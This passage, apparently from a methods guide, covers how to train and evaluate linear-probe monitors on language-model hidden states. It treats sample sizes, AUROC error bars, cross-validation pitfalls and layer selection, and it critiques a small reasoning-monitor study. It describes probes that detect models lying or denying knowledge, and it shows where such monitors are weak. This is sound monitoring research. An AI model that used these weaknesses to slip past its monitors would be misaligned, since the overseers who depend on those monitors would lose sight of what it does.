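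More training data on one kind of lie can also make a probe worse at detecting other kinds. The team tested the probes, without retraining them, on models that denied knowing something, picked a wrong answer or misdescribed themselves. For probes that used six layers, the average AUROC on these lies was 0.695 after training on 100 transcripts, peaked at 0.701 with 300 and fell to 0.668 with 3,000. Over the same range, the AUROC on the original kind of lie rose from 0.94 to 0.99.

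The average covers 11 combinations of model and lie type, and the results differed widely among them. Four improved with more data and seven got worse. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes increasingly relied on traces of the instruction to deceive, which was present in every training lie. A learning curve measured on the same kind of examples as the training data would not show this, so a second curve on a different kind is worth plotting.

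### Getting more from a few labels

A few dozen labelled examples are more useful if the probe has already been trained on data that is easier to obtain. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues report that adding 32 labelled conversations from the intended setting raised the mean AUROC of their high-stakes probes from 0.91 to 0.94. With 256 conversations, the mean rose above 0.97, higher than that of a prompted Llama-3.3-70B.

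The team had first trained these probes on about 8,000 synthetic conversations, so the result doesn't mean that 32 examples are enough to build a probe. They then trained the probes for 20 more passes over the new conversations, half of which were high-stakes, and repeated the experiment five times. Probes trained only on the new conversations did much worse when there were few conversations, and the synthetic data still helped when there were 256. Continuing the training worked slightly better than training new probes on the two sets combined, perhaps because a few dozen conversations have little influence among 8,000.

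The best pooling rule can also depend on the number of training examples. McKenzie and colleagues found that averaging over tokens did best with small training sets, while attention weighting, which has twice as many parameters to learn, did best only with more data.

Another option is to make the unwanted state easier to find in the hidden states. Tillman and Mossing added a question after each passage, such as whether it contained violence, and probed the last token, as Cunningham, Peng and colleagues did. They compared this prompted probe with an ordinary last-token probe on harassment, violence, false answers and the sentiment of film reviews. The prompted probe was generally the most data-efficient method, and its lead over the ordinary probe was largest when there were few training examples.

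One would expect this if the question moves the two classes further apart. In the formula with d = 2,560, increasing Δ from 4 to 6 raises the AUROC from 0.72 to 0.90 for 10 positives and 25 negatives. With 1,000 of each, the AUROC has hardly any room to improve. But in this version the model has to process the reformatted passage and the question, so the probe loses much of its advantage in compute.

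Tillman and Mossing also used GPT-4o as a monitor by asking it the question directly. This was hard to outperform with a small training set, but with enough data the probes could do better, and they were far better at detecting false answers. A developer with very few examples should therefore compare the probe with a prompted judge before collecting more.

Probes on larger models may also need fewer examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim repeated the spam experiment on several Qwen3 models and found that probes on larger models often did better with 1 to 10 positive examples. But on text messages, a probe on the 1.7-billion-parameter model sometimes beat one on the 4-billion-parameter model.

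Sparse autoencoders have helped less reliably. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few features out of many thousands, in the hope that each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept. A probe that uses only the most relevant features has far fewer weights to learn, which should help when data is scarce.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether sparse-autoencoder probes help on 113 datasets with 2 to 1,024 training examples. For each dataset, they used validation data to pick the best of five ordinary methods, then picked again with sparse-autoencoder probes added to the choices. Adding these probes brought no average gain at any training size, or when the share of positives varied from 5% to 95%. Tillman and Mossing had more success with sparse autoencoders when they took the maximum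 of each feature over all tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues also found this kind of pooling promising, but they got similar results from simpler methods that used all the tokens. Their advice to start with a well-tuned ordinary probe seems sound, given the number of datasets they tested.

### Why there is no universal minimum

The formula for two spherical clouds can be solved for the number of training examples needed to reach a chosen AUROC. The table shows the results for an AUROC of 0.95 with d = 2,560.

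| Distance between the classes, Δ | Examples needed of each class | Highest possible AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | About 25 | Nearly 1 |
| 4 | About 160 | 0.998 |
| 3 | About 860 | 0.98 |
| 2 | No number is enough | 0.92 |

The number of examples needed also depends on the target AUROC. For Δ = 4, reaching 0.99 takes about 670 examples of each class, four times as many as reaching 0.95. A rule such as "200 examples are enough" therefore holds only under assumptions about all of these quantities.

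The formula doesn't account for the several forms a real unwanted state can take. Checkervarty compared three concepts on Gemma 3 27B: whether a conversation is high-stakes, whether a reply could lead to someone being hurt, and whether a reply follows the user's instructions. Four language models wrote the training conversations, and Checkervarty trained probes on 10 to 590 of them, with eight random draws at each size. The test data came from 14 collections, each with a different kind of conversation.

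To compare the curves, Checkervarty fitted each one with the function

A(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)^(−k))

where A(n) is the AUROC after n examples, L is where the curve starts, U is the level it approaches and k sets how sharply it rises. The half-gain size, m, is the number of examples at which the probe has made half of its total gain. If k = 1, it takes 4m examples to get 80% of the gain and 9m to get 90%.

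The median half-gain size was 22 examples for high-stakes conversations, 22 for harmful replies and 164 for following instructions. When a probe was trained and tested on a single kind of conversation, the median was only 7 to 11 examples for all three concepts. Following instructions needed more examples overall because probes transferred less well from one kind to another. After training on one kind, probes had a typical AUROC of 0.98 on other kinds of high-stakes conversation, 0.86 on other kinds of harmful reply and 0.80 on other ways of following or ignoring instructions.

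Ways to ignore an instruction include refusing without good reason, contradicting a document the user supplied and embellishing a text. A probe trained on many refusals learns little about embellishment, so the developer needs examples of every form. For a state like "high-stakes", examples of one form cover most of the others, and further forms add little.

Checkervarty's figures understate the labels needed from scratch, because they leave out a separate set of labelled conversations used to decide when to stop training. This set contained 290 to 1,908 examples, depending on the concept, so a probe reported to need 80 examples also relied on several hundred more. The ranking of the concepts is better supported than the exact numbers, because it held for four probed models (except the smallest, which could not learn to recognise followed instructions at all) and with both real and synthetic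 training data.

Before collecting a large dataset, a developer can run the same check on a small one by listing the forms the unwanted state can take, generating a few dozen examples of each, training a probe on one form and testing it on the rest. High AUROCs suggest that a modest dataset will be enough, while low ones suggest that the developer should plan to collect training data for each form separately.

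### Plotting a learning curve

Suppose a developer has 400 independent agent runs, 100 of which contain the unwanted state. The developer sets aside 80 runs for testing, 20 of them positive, and keeps 320 for training. Good training sizes are 40, 80, 160 and 320, because they make it easy to see what each doubling adds.

The developer shuffles the 80 training positives and the 240 training negatives separately. The smallest training set has the first 10 positives and the first 30 negatives, the next has the first 20 and 60, and so on. Goyal and colleagues drew their examples this way. Each larger set contains the smaller ones, so the curve reflects the effect of adding data rather than the luck of a completely new draw. Every set is a quarter positives, so changes in class balance don't distort the curve.

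Training once at each size gives a jagged line, so the developer repeats the procedure at least eight times with new shuffles and plots the average and spread at each size. If the test set stays the same, the spread shrinks artificially at larger sizes because the draws overlap more. Two draws of 160 runs share about half their runs, and all draws of 320 are identical. Choosing new test runs in each repetition avoids this problem.

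Probes trained on the same draw of training examples are not independent, so training more of them can't replace new draws. Goyal and colleagues calculated that treating all 64 of their probes per setting as independent would have made the typical confidence interval about half as wide as it should be. Even a correct interval leaves out the uncertainty from the test set, which is large with 20 positive runs.

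Every choice, as well as the standardisation, must be based only on the training set of the size being tested. If the developer picks the layer and λ using all 320 runs, the result at 40 runs will overstate what someone with only 40 could achieve. Validation examples count towards the total, as they did in the lie-detection experiments.

The last doubling is the most useful part of the curve. If the average AUROCs are 0.71, 0.79, 0.85 and 0.89, the final 160 runs added 0.04 and another 320 would probably help. If they are 0.86, 0.90, 0.91 and 0.91, more runs of the same kind are unlikely to be worth the effort. Checkervarty regarded a curve as flat once no further doubling added more than 0.01. But even with eight draws, the standard error of each gain was between 0.005 and 0.01, so the point where a curve seems to level off can easily shift by one doubling.

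If accuracy levels off below what the operator needs, the developer needs a different layer or pooling rule, or new kinds of examples. To check whether the examples are too similar, the developer can plot two curves from the same data, one that adds steps from the runs already included and one that adds new runs. If only the second keeps rising, further labelling should go into new runs.

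## How wide the error on a reported AUROC is

An AUROC of 0.84 measured on 50 positive and 50 negative examples has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.76 to 0.92, so the monitor could be mediocre or quite good. (Intervals computed this way contain the true value in about 95% of repeated samples.) With 200 examples of each class, the interval narrows to about 0.80 to 0.88. Both intervals assume that the examples are independent and that the developer didn't choose the probe based on its score on them. If either assumption fails, the real uncertainty is larger.

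### Few training examples and few test examples

Adding test examples narrows the confidence interval on a probe's AUROC but doesn't improve the probe. A developer who trains on 10,000 examples and tests on 40 may have an excellent probe but can't be sure of it. With 40 training examples and 10,000 test examples, the developer would get a precise measurement of a probe that is probably mediocre because it had too little training data.

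In *Limitations of Assessing Active Learning Performance at Runtime*, Kottke, Schellinger and colleagues (2019) took one fixed classifier for a very easy problem and measured its accuracy 1,000 times on fresh test sets of 5, 10, 20 or 100 examples. With 5 examples, the measured accuracy can only be a multiple of 20%, and a single measurement is weak evidence of the classifier's accuracy.

Cross-validation on a small dataset is short of both training and test data, because each probe trains on only part of the dataset and the test scores still come from the same few examples. When Kottke and colleagues cross-validated a classifier on 20 labels, two-fold cross-validation, which trains on 10 examples at a time, gave the least accurate estimate on average. Leaving out one example at a time, which trains on 19, gave the most accurate.

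The formula for two round clouds can be used to estimate the bias. With d = 2,560, Δ = 4 and 50 examples of each class, a probe trained on all the examples has an expected AUROC of 0.85. Five-fold cross-validation trains on 40 examples of each class and would give 0.83 on average, while two-fold would give 0.78. The five-fold bias of 0.02 is much smaller than the uncertainty of ±0.08 from having so few test scores.

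### The Hanley–McNeil standard error

The standard error is the typical distance between a measured AUROC and the true one. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, gave a formula for it that needs only the AUROC, written θ, and the numbers of positives n₊ and negatives n₋:

SE = √{[θ(1 − θ) + (n₊ − 1)(Q₁ − θ²) + (n₋ − 1)(Q₂ − θ²)] / (n₊ · n₋)}

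Q₁ = θ / (2 − θ)

Q₂ = 2θ² / (1 + θ)

Q₁ is the probability that two random positives both score above the same random negative. Q₂ is the probability that one random positive scores above two random negatives. These expressions are exact for scores with a negative exponential distribution, but Hanley and McNeil found that other common distributions give nearly the same standard error.

For θ = 0.84, Q₁ is 0.724, Q₂ is 0.767 and θ² is 0.706. With 50 examples of each class, the sum in square brackets is 0.134 + 49 × 0.0185 + 49 × 0.0614, or about 4.05. Dividing by 2,500 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.040. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, or ±0.08.

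| Positives | Negatives | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.078 | ±0.15 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.040 | ±0.08 |
| 50 | 5,000 | 0.035 | ±0.07 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.028 | ±0.06 |
| 200 | 200 | 0.020 | ±0.04 |

Halving the interval takes four times as many examples, and they have to include the rarer class. Adding 4,950 negatives to 50 positives helps less than adding 50 examples of each class. For large samples, the squared standard error is roughly

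(Q₂ − θ²)/n₊ + (Q₁ − θ²)/n₋

With thousands of negatives, the second term nearly disappears, but the first stays the same. The developer then knows almost exactly where each of the 50 positives ranks among the negatives, but still has only 50 examples of what positives in general look like. A report that gives "5,050 test examples" without the class counts can therefore make the AUROC seem much more precise than it is.

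### DeLong and bootstrap intervals

A developer who has the individual scores can estimate the standard error without assuming a distribution. *Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves* (DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson, 1988) introduced the usual method. The developer computes the share of negatives that each positive outscores and the share of positives that outscore each negative, counting ties as half. The squared standard error is the variance of the positives' shares divided by n₊ plus the variance of the negatives' shares divided by n₋.

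In the earlier example with seven scores, the three positives have shares of 1, 0.75 and 0.625, and the four negatives have shares of 0.33, 0.83, 1 and 1. The variances are 0.036 and 0.100, so the standard error is √(0.036/3 + 0.100/4), or 0.19. The 95% interval around 0.79 runs from 0.41 to 1.17, although an AUROC can't exceed 1. The interval includes both 0.5 and 1, so seven examples are too few to distinguish a useless probe from a perfect one.

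The bootstrap estimates the error by resampling the test set instead of using a formula. It draws n₊ positives and n₋ negatives at random, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It computes the AUROC of this resample, repeats this thousands of times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Both methods become unreliable when the AUROC is near 1. *A modified Wald interval for the area under the ROC curve* (Kottas, Kuss and Zapf, 2014) simulated 10,000 studies with 20 examples of each class and a true AUROC of about 0.9. A 95% interval closely related to DeLong's contained the true value in only 89% of them. A symmetric interval fits poorly here because a measured AUROC can fall much further below 0.9 than it can rise above it.

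The usual remedy is to compute the interval for log(θ/(1 − θ)), which has no upper limit, and convert its endpoints back to AUROCs. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* gives the example of an AUROC of 0.9 measured on ten active compounds and many inactive ones. The standard error is 0.065, so two standard errors either side gives 0.77 to 1.03. On the transformed scale, the estimate is 2.20 with a standard error of 0.72, and the converted interval is about 0.68 to 0.97. In simulations by Kottas and colleagues, transformed intervals contained the true value about as often as they should.

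If every positive outscores every negative, the AUROC is 1, and neither this remedy nor the methods above give a usable interval. The DeLong standard error is zero, every bootstrap resample has an AUROC of 1, and log(θ/(1 − θ)) is infinite. Software may still print an interval. Marchenko (2009), in *Roctab and binomial exact confidence interval*, replied to a user whose program had reported an interval of 0.0002 to 0.05 for an AUROC of 1 on 109 observations. Kottas and colleagues also tested the Wilson interval, a method for simple proportions that still works at 1. With 40 examples split evenly between positives and negatives, it gives 0.91 to 1.

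When a test set has very few positives, the bootstrap can also give a misleading interval at any AUROC, because it resamples only the examples in that set. Suppose the probe misses one form of the unwanted state that makes up a tenth of all positives. A test set with ten positives has a 35% chance of containing none of that form. No resample will contain it either, so the interval will be too high and too narrow.

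### Resampling whole tasks

All these methods assume that rows are independent. When rows come in groups, such as steps from one agent run, the bootstrap should draw whole runs with replacement and include every row of each. If runs share tasks or scenarios, it should draw those instead. The interval's width then roughly reflects the number of groups. With only five or ten groups, the interval is still unreliable because so few groups may not be representative.

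Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) used this kind of bootstrap in *Confidence Without Cause*, a study of physics problems. They built families of four prompts that differed only in one irrelevant detail, such as the area of the laboratory floor in a question about kinetic energy. They labelled a family "sensitive" if changing the detail cut the probability that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct assigned to the correct answer by a factor of about 1.65 or more. They then tested whether a linear probe could recognise sensitive families from the prompts' hidden states, before the model had written an answer.

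On 135 families, 70 of them sensitive, the probe had an AUROC of 0.760, with an interval of 0.675 to 0.838. The probe could have been partly detecting difficulty, because the model is often sensitive on problems it finds hard. After the researchers removed the part of the score that a probe for correct answers could explain, the AUROC was 0.74, with an interval of 0.65 to 0.82. Both intervals are above 0.5, so the probe was better than chance, but 135 families are too few to tell whether it was fairly weak or fairly good.

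The Hanley–McNeil formula with 70 positives and 65 negatives gives 0.68 to 0.84 for the first result, almost the same as the bootstrap. In that analysis, the probe gave each family one score. The researchers also scored the prompts separately and got an AUROC of 0.747 with an interval of 0.704 to 0.787, which is about half as wide. The bootstrap would give this width if it treated the four prompts in each family as independent, since √4 = 2. The researchers say they resampled families to get their intervals, and they don't explain the difference. The wider interval is safer to use, because the four prompts share a label and nearly all their text.

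### Pitfalls of cross-validation

When a dataset has few positives, a random fold may contain none, which leaves that fold's AUROC undefined. If 10 of 200 examples are positive, there is about a 46% chance that this happens to at least one of five folds. Stratifying prevents this by putting two positives in each fold. When groups of examples have to stay in the same fold, the developer should assign the groups so that every fold has positives, which may mean using fewer folds.

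Five folds also produce five probes, whose scores may not be on the same scale. Suppose one fold has a positive that scores 0.9 and a negative that scores 0.7, and another has a positive at 0.6 and a negative at 0.4. Each fold has an AUROC of 1, so the average is 1. If the developer pools all four scores, the positive at 0.6 ranks below the negative at 0.7, and the AUROC is 0.75.

Averaging the five folds' AUROCs avoids comparing scores from different probes, but the AUROC of a fold with two positives is extremely noisy. Pooling the folds' scores uses more pairs, but it measures how well one threshold would work for all five probes, which isn't quite what the developer wants to know about the one probe they will deploy. Averaging is reasonable when each fold has enough positives. A large gap between the averaged and pooled AUROCs is a sign that the probes' scores are on different scales.

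Pooling held-out scores can give a badly wrong AUROC when the developer leaves out one example at a time. For example, a useless probe might always output the share of positives in its training data. With 10 positives and 10 negatives, holding out a positive leaves 9 positives among the 19 training examples, so the probe gives it a score of 9/19, or 0.47. A held-out negative gets 10/19, or 0.53. Every positive therefore scores below every negative, and the AUROC is 0 instead of 0.5. Real probes can have a milder form of this bias. The developer can avoid it by leaving out one positive and one negative at a time and comparing only those two, which takes 100 fits in this example.

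Pooling different kinds of example can also make a probe look better than it is. Mishra and colleagues froze a trained probe and tested it on 15 new families. Its AUROC was 0.820 on all 15 together, but only 0.667 on the five with a distracting quantity and 0.688 on the ten that restated a quantity in other units. Of the 50 pairs behind the pooled figure, 22 compare families of the same type, and the probe ranked 15 of those correctly. It ranked 26 of the other 28 correctly, mostly because it gave higher scores to the type that was more often sensitive.

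Different random splits of the same data give different AUROCs. Repeating cross-validation with, say, 20 splits and averaging the results removes most of this variation. But the spread across repetitions is not a confidence interval, because every repetition uses the same examples. The standard deviation across five folds divided by √5 is not a reliable error estimate either. Any two of the five training sets share three-quarters of their examples, so the AUROCs from the folds are not independent.

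A bootstrap of the held-out scores keeps the fitted probes fixed, so it doesn't measure how much the AUROC would change with new training data. The developer shouldn't resample the data before splitting it into folds, because copies of the same example could then land in both the training and the test set.

### The best of many layers under pure chance

Suppose the hidden states contain no information about the unwanted state, so every layer's true AUROC is 0.5. The developer tests a probe on each layer and reports the best. At θ = 0.5, the Hanley–McNeil formula simplifies to

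SE = √[(n₊ + n₋ + 1) / (12 · n₊ · n₋)]

With 20 examples of each class, the AUROC of a probe that performs at chance has a standard deviation of 0.092. The largest of 32 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.07 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected best AUROC across 32 layers is 0.5 + 2.07 × 0.092, or 0.69. The table shows the expected best AUROC for other numbers of layers and examples.

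| Test examples | Best of 10 | Best of 32 | Best of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of each class | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| 50 of each class | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| 200 of each class | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.57 |

With 20 examples of each class and one probe for each of 32 layers, the chance that at least one useless probe reaches an AUROC of 0.70 is about 40%. An ordinary confidence interval around the best probe's AUROC doesn't correct for this, because the formula doesn't account for choosing that probe from 32.

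These figures overstate the problem for layers, because neighbouring layers have similar hidden states and their probes tend to succeed and fail together. The optimism is also smaller when the probes detect something real, because the best layer's higher AUROC then partly reflects a better probe. But developers often also try several pooling rules, penalties and ways of labelling the data, each of which adds candidates.

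The physics AUROC of 0.760 is the highest of 28 layers, and Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that its interval isn't adjusted for picking the best layer. With 70 positives and 65 negatives, the best of 28 independent probes with no predictive power would average about 0.60. Picking the best layer therefore can't explain the whole result, though 0.760 is probably a little too high.

### Nested cross-validation and permutation tests

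The simplest way to avoid this optimism is to choose the layer by cross-validation on the training data, as Bajwa and Poesio did, and to compute the AUROC and its interval on separate data.

A developer with too little data to set some aside can use nested cross-validation. The outer loop holds out each fold in turn. An inner cross-validation on the remaining folds picks the layer and penalty, and the developer then refits the probe on those folds with the chosen settings and scores the held-out fold. With five outer folds, five inner folds, 32 layers and five penalties, this takes 4,000 fits plus five refits, which is feasible for linear probes. Mishra and colleagues chose the penalty within each training fold but picked the layer by comparing the final scores, so their procedure was only partly nested.

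Nested cross-validation estimates how well the whole procedure works, including the choice of settings, and the chosen settings may differ between outer folds. For one baseline that used no hidden states, the physics study reports regularisation strengths of 0.01, 0.01, 100, 10 and 0.01 in its five outer folds. This range suggests that the data are barely sufficient to tell good settings from bad ones.

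A permutation test checks whether a result could have arisen by chance. The developer shuffles the labels, repeats the entire procedure, including the choice of layer, and records the final AUROC. After doing this B times, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffled results at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

The developer also picks the best layer for each shuffle, so the comparison accounts for layer selection. If all steps of a run share a label, the developer has to shuffle labels between runs, because shuffling individual steps would make chance results seem less variable than they are. A small p-value shows only that the hidden states predict the labels in some way. It doesn't show whether the AUROC is high enough to be useful, or whether the probe relies on something trivial such as the topic.

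The shuffled results should also average close to 0.5. Mishra and colleagues tested their probe on areas of physics absent from its training data and got an AUROC of 0.750, against an average of 0.734 for 1,000 shuffles (p = 0.368). They conclude that they haven't shown the probe works in new areas. But an average of 0.734 means the shuffling left most of the signal in place, so the p-value is weak evidence of whether the probe works there.

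### One hundred seeds per design

Another form of selection is choosing among seeds, the numbers that set a non-linear probe's random starting weights. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe design with 100 seeds, then compared the test error of the probe with the lowest validation error to that of the probe with the median validation error. Selecting the seed this way lowered the weighted test error by a median of 0.003 and a mean of 0.008 across designs. Switching from the plain linear probe to the best design lowered it much more, from 0.064 to 0.025.

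These gains are credible because the validation and test sets shared no prompts. For many designs, another seed had a much lower test error than the chosen one, but the team could identify it only from the test results. Reporting that seed would have repeated the mistake of reporting the best of many layers.

The error bars for probes and judge models in the Gemini study also can't be compared directly, because they measure different things. The probes' bars show how much the test error would vary if the team trained another 100 seeds and picked the best again. The judge models' bars show the uncertainty from the limited number of test examples. The probes were tested on the same limited data, but their bars leave out this uncertainty.

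### Comparing two monitors

Showing that one monitor beats another is harder than showing that either beats chance. Hanley and McNeil calculated that if two monitors have true AUROCs of 0.825 and 0.90, a one-sided test needs 176 positives and 176 negatives for each monitor to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference.

Testing both monitors on the same examples usually requires fewer, because an unusually hard example tends to lower both scores. The squared standard error of the difference is

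SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r · SE₁ · SE₂

where r is the correlation between the two AUROCs. If both standard errors are 0.04, the 95% interval for the difference is ±0.11 when r = 0 and ±0.07 when r = 0.6. *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983) gives a table for estimating r, and the method of DeLong and colleagues estimates it from the scores. In a bootstrap, it is enough to score both monitors on each resample and record the difference.

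Mishra and colleagues compared their probe this way with a simple classifier based on how uncertain the model was about its next token. The probe's AUROC was 0.033 higher, but the interval for the difference ran from −0.074 to 0.141. The study therefore doesn't show that reading hidden states worked better than the simple classifier, even though the probe clearly beat chance. Checking whether separate intervals for the two AUROCs overlap would be a poor substitute, since it ignores their correlation.

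### What a report should state

A confidence interval applies only to data like the test set. The best of Bajwa and Poesio's deception probes had an AUROC of 0.992 on 27 scenarios in which only the background information made the answer deceptive. The lower end of its confidence interval is about 0.97 by the Hanley–McNeil formula. But none of their probes scored above 0.706 on 371 role-playing scenarios in which the answers themselves differed. A report therefore needs to describe the test data as well as give its size.

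The table lists the minimum that a reader needs to judge an AUROC, with the answers for the physics study's main result.

| What to state | Physics-shortcut study |
|---|---|
| Positives, negatives and independent groups | 70 sensitive and 65 stable families, with four prompts in each |
| How the test data relates to the training data | Same benchmark; 71% of held-out families share a cluster of similar templates with training families |
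| How the split and the AUROC were computed | One whole family left out at a time |
| Interval, method and resampled unit | 0.675 to 0.838, from 10,000 bootstrap resamples of families |
| What the developer tried, and which data decided | Best of 28 layers, chosen on the same 135 families; interval not adjusted |
| Difference from a cheap baseline on the same examples | 0.033 above the uncertainty classifier, with an interval of −0.074 to 0.141 |
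| Errors at a usable threshold | 71% of sensitive families missed when 10% of stable ones raise an alarm |

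## A worked case: a monitor trained on 35 labelled steps

In April 2026, a feasibility study presented the Cognitive Companion, a monitor meant to detect when a language model's reasoning goes wrong and steer it back. The study reports a linear probe with a cross-validated AUROC of 0.84, no measured overhead and a larger average benefit than a judge model. However, the AUROC is based on only ten examples of bad reasoning, and most of the benefit comes from one task. The probe that intervened was also probably not the one that scored 0.84.

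### The monitor and its data

The monitored model was Gemma 4 E4B, a small open-weight model with 42 layers and 4.5 billion effective parameters, according to Google DeepMind. The researchers gave it six tasks, and it worked through each in six steps. They expected it to go round in circles on two philosophical puzzles with no agreed answer, the Liar Paradox and the Ship of Theseus, and to wander on two tasks about consciousness and the design of a startup. The last two tasks, choosing a database and designing an algorithm, had a clear end point.

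The researchers built two versions of the monitor. In one, Gemma itself was the judge, reading the three latest steps after every second step and reporting whether the reasoning was on track, looping, drifting or stuck. This took about 11% of the running time. The other version was a logistic regression probe on hidden states of width 2,560, averaged over the last ten tokens. It had no measurable overhead, which is believable because each check needs only about 5,000 operations. When either version raised an alarm, it silently added guidance to the model's context.

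The researchers labelled the training data by running the judge after every step and merging "looping", "drifting" and "stuck" into a single label, "degraded". Their best session produced 25 on-track steps and 10 degraded ones. The table shows the results at the four layers they tried, with 95% intervals from the Hanley–McNeil formula.

| Layer | Training AUROC | Cross-validated AUROC | 95% interval |
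|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.000 | 0.78 | 0.59 to 0.97 |
| 28 | 1.000 | 0.84 | 0.67 to 1.00 |
| 34 | 1.000 | 0.72 | 0.52 to 0.92 |
| 40 | 1.000 | 0.72 | 0.52 to 0.92 |

The training scores can be ignored, since a probe with 2,561 adjustable numbers can fit almost any labelling of 35 steps.

### How much 0.84 establishes

The interval for layer 28 covers the AUROCs of both a poor monitor and a nearly perfect one. Computing it on the log-odds scale, which is better suited to AUROCs near 1, lowers it to about 0.61 to 0.95.

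The score is also based on few comparisons. By default, scikit-learn's *cross_val_score*, a standard Python tool, splits the data into five folds with the same class balance. If the study used this default, each fold would hold two degraded and five on-track steps, which makes ten pairs per fold and 50 in all. Layer 28's AUROC of 0.84 would then mean that the probe ordered 42 of the 50 pairs correctly, compared with 39 for layer 20 and 36 for each of the other two layers. Each degraded step appears in five pairs, so changing one step's score could eliminate layer 28's three-pair lead over layer 20.

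The gap of 0.12 between the best and worst layers is no more conclusive. Even if the AUROCs of two layers had a correlation of 0.8, the 95% interval for their difference would be about 0.12 ± 0.12, which just reaches zero. This interval also ignores that the researchers chose layer 28 because it had the highest AUROC. The average over all four layers, 0.765, is a fairer estimate of the AUROC of a layer chosen in advance.

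These calculations all treat the 35 steps as independent, which they aren't. The researchers collected eight steps per task, so 35 steps would come from about five tasks, or possibly fewer, since the main experiment from that session used only the Liar Paradox. If there were five tasks with seven steps each, and steps from the same task had a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of steps would be 35 / (1 + 6 × 0.5), or about 9. The standard error would double, and the interval for 0.84 would start at about 0.51.

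This affects how strong the evidence is that the probe beats chance. With 35 independent steps, the probability that at least one of four useless, unrelated probes would reach an AUROC of 0.84 is about 0.4%. With the doubled standard error, it is about 22%. The second figure is too high if the layers behave alike. The correlation of 0.5 is a guess, but the study's data can't rule it out.

A second session did not help, because only 3 of its 32 steps were degraded. In five-fold cross-validation, at least two folds had no degraded step, so the AUROC was undefined. Three folds would have given a value, but it would have been too imprecise to be useful. With 3 positives and 29 negatives, an AUROC of 0.84 has an interval of ±0.29.

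### A model marking its own work

Even a precise AUROC would only have shown how well the probe predicts the judge's verdicts, which are proxy labels. These labels may be unreliable because the judge is a small model and sees only three steps at a time, so it can miss a loop that takes four steps to repeat.

Small models can be bad at recognising repetitive reasoning. *Speculative Probing* (Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov, 2026) asked GPT-5.4-mini whether chains of reasoning were repetitive. Its answers matched the larger GPT-5.4's labels only 51.5% of the time on a balanced test set, where guessing would get 50%. GPT-5.4-mini had to answer yes or no without any examples, and a different prompt might have done better. Nobody has checked whether Gemma 4 E4B detects looping any better, which would be worth doing before using its answers as labels.

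Random mistakes by the judge would make the probe look worse than it is. For instance, if two of the ten steps labelled "degraded" were really on track, an AUROC of 0.84 on the judge's labels would correspond to about 0.93 on correct ones. Mistakes that the probe shares with the judge would make it look better than it is. The judge and the monitored model are the same model, so the hidden states may well contain whatever causes the judge's mistakes, and the probe would score higher for detecting it.

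Merging three kinds of trouble into one label makes the shortage of examples worse. Ten examples split among looping, drifting and being stuck average three or four of each, and a probe trained on one kind may not detect the others.

### Did the interventions help?

The study's main comparison covered all six tasks, with three runs of each task for the unmonitored model, the judge and the probe. Gemma graded its own steps from 0 to 10 for relevance, progress and coherence. The researchers then computed Cohen's d, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. They call a d above 0.8 a large effect.

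| Task | Effect of the judge | Effect of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Liar Paradox | +0.71 | +2.04 |
| Ship of Theseus | −0.82 | −0.82 |
| Startup design | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Consciousness | +0.43 | +0.87 |
| Database choice | −0.82 | 0.00 |
| Algorithm design | +0.77 | +0.73 |
| Average | +0.05 | +0.47 |

The probe's average effect is +0.47, much higher than the judge's, but it falls to about +0.16 without the Liar Paradox. The effects also vary a lot between tasks, with a standard deviation of 0.89. If we treat the six tasks as a sample of all the tasks one might try, the 95% intervals include zero both for the probe's average effect (−0.56 to +1.50) and for its advantage over the judge (−0.16 to +1.01).

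The Liar Paradox result is fairly weak evidence. If the probe did nothing and scores were normally distributed, comparing three runs with three others would produce an effect of at least 2.04 in either direction about 7% of the time. With six tasks, at least one would show an effect this large about a third of the time.

Oddly, the table also lists an effect size of exactly −0.82 three times. With three runs per condition, Cohen's d has this size whenever five of the six runs get the same score and the sixth gets a different one. The size of the difference doesn't matter, so one run scoring 8.9 when the other five scored 9.0 would count as a large effect. This probably happened here, given that the scores were bunched near the top of the scale. In an earlier experiment on the Liar Paradox, the unmonitored model gave itself an average of 8.8.

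Repetition is a better outcome because a program can measure it without using Gemma. The researchers measured it as the share of distinct words that two consecutive steps have in common. The probe reduced repetition by 0.65 standard deviations on average, but the interval runs from a reduction of 1.80 to an increase of 0.51. The judge had cut repetition by at least 52% in two early sessions on the Liar Paradox, but it made no difference on average across the six tasks.

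The study's figures are inconsistent on what the researchers consider their most useful finding, that the monitors help on loop-prone and open-ended tasks but not on structured ones. In the study's summary, the judge's average effect is +0.37 on the two loop-prone tasks and −0.29 on the two structured ones, and the probe's is 0.00 on the structured ones. Averaging the task results in the table above gives about −0.06, −0.03 and +0.37 respectively. By those averages, the probe did about as well on the structured tasks as on the two loop-prone ones (+0.44). I would not switch a monitor on or off by task type on this evidence.

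In several of the study's experiments, the monitor never intervened, yet the model's reasoning scored about as well as the unmonitored model's or better. The researchers call this a "presence effect" and suggest that it comes from self-grading bias, random variation or some influence from starting the monitor. Random variation is the most likely explanation, because a probe that only reads hidden states can't change the text. If so, noise alone can produce score differences of this size.

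### Which probe intervened

The AUROC of 0.84 comes from the first session, and the six-task comparison comes from the second, which had three degraded steps. The study says the second session's probe was trained on tasks from the same collection as the evaluation, so it was most likely a new probe fitted to that session's labels. If so, the intervention results come from a probe with three positive training examples and no valid AUROC, and the two headline results can't support each other because the 0.84 was measured on a different probe.

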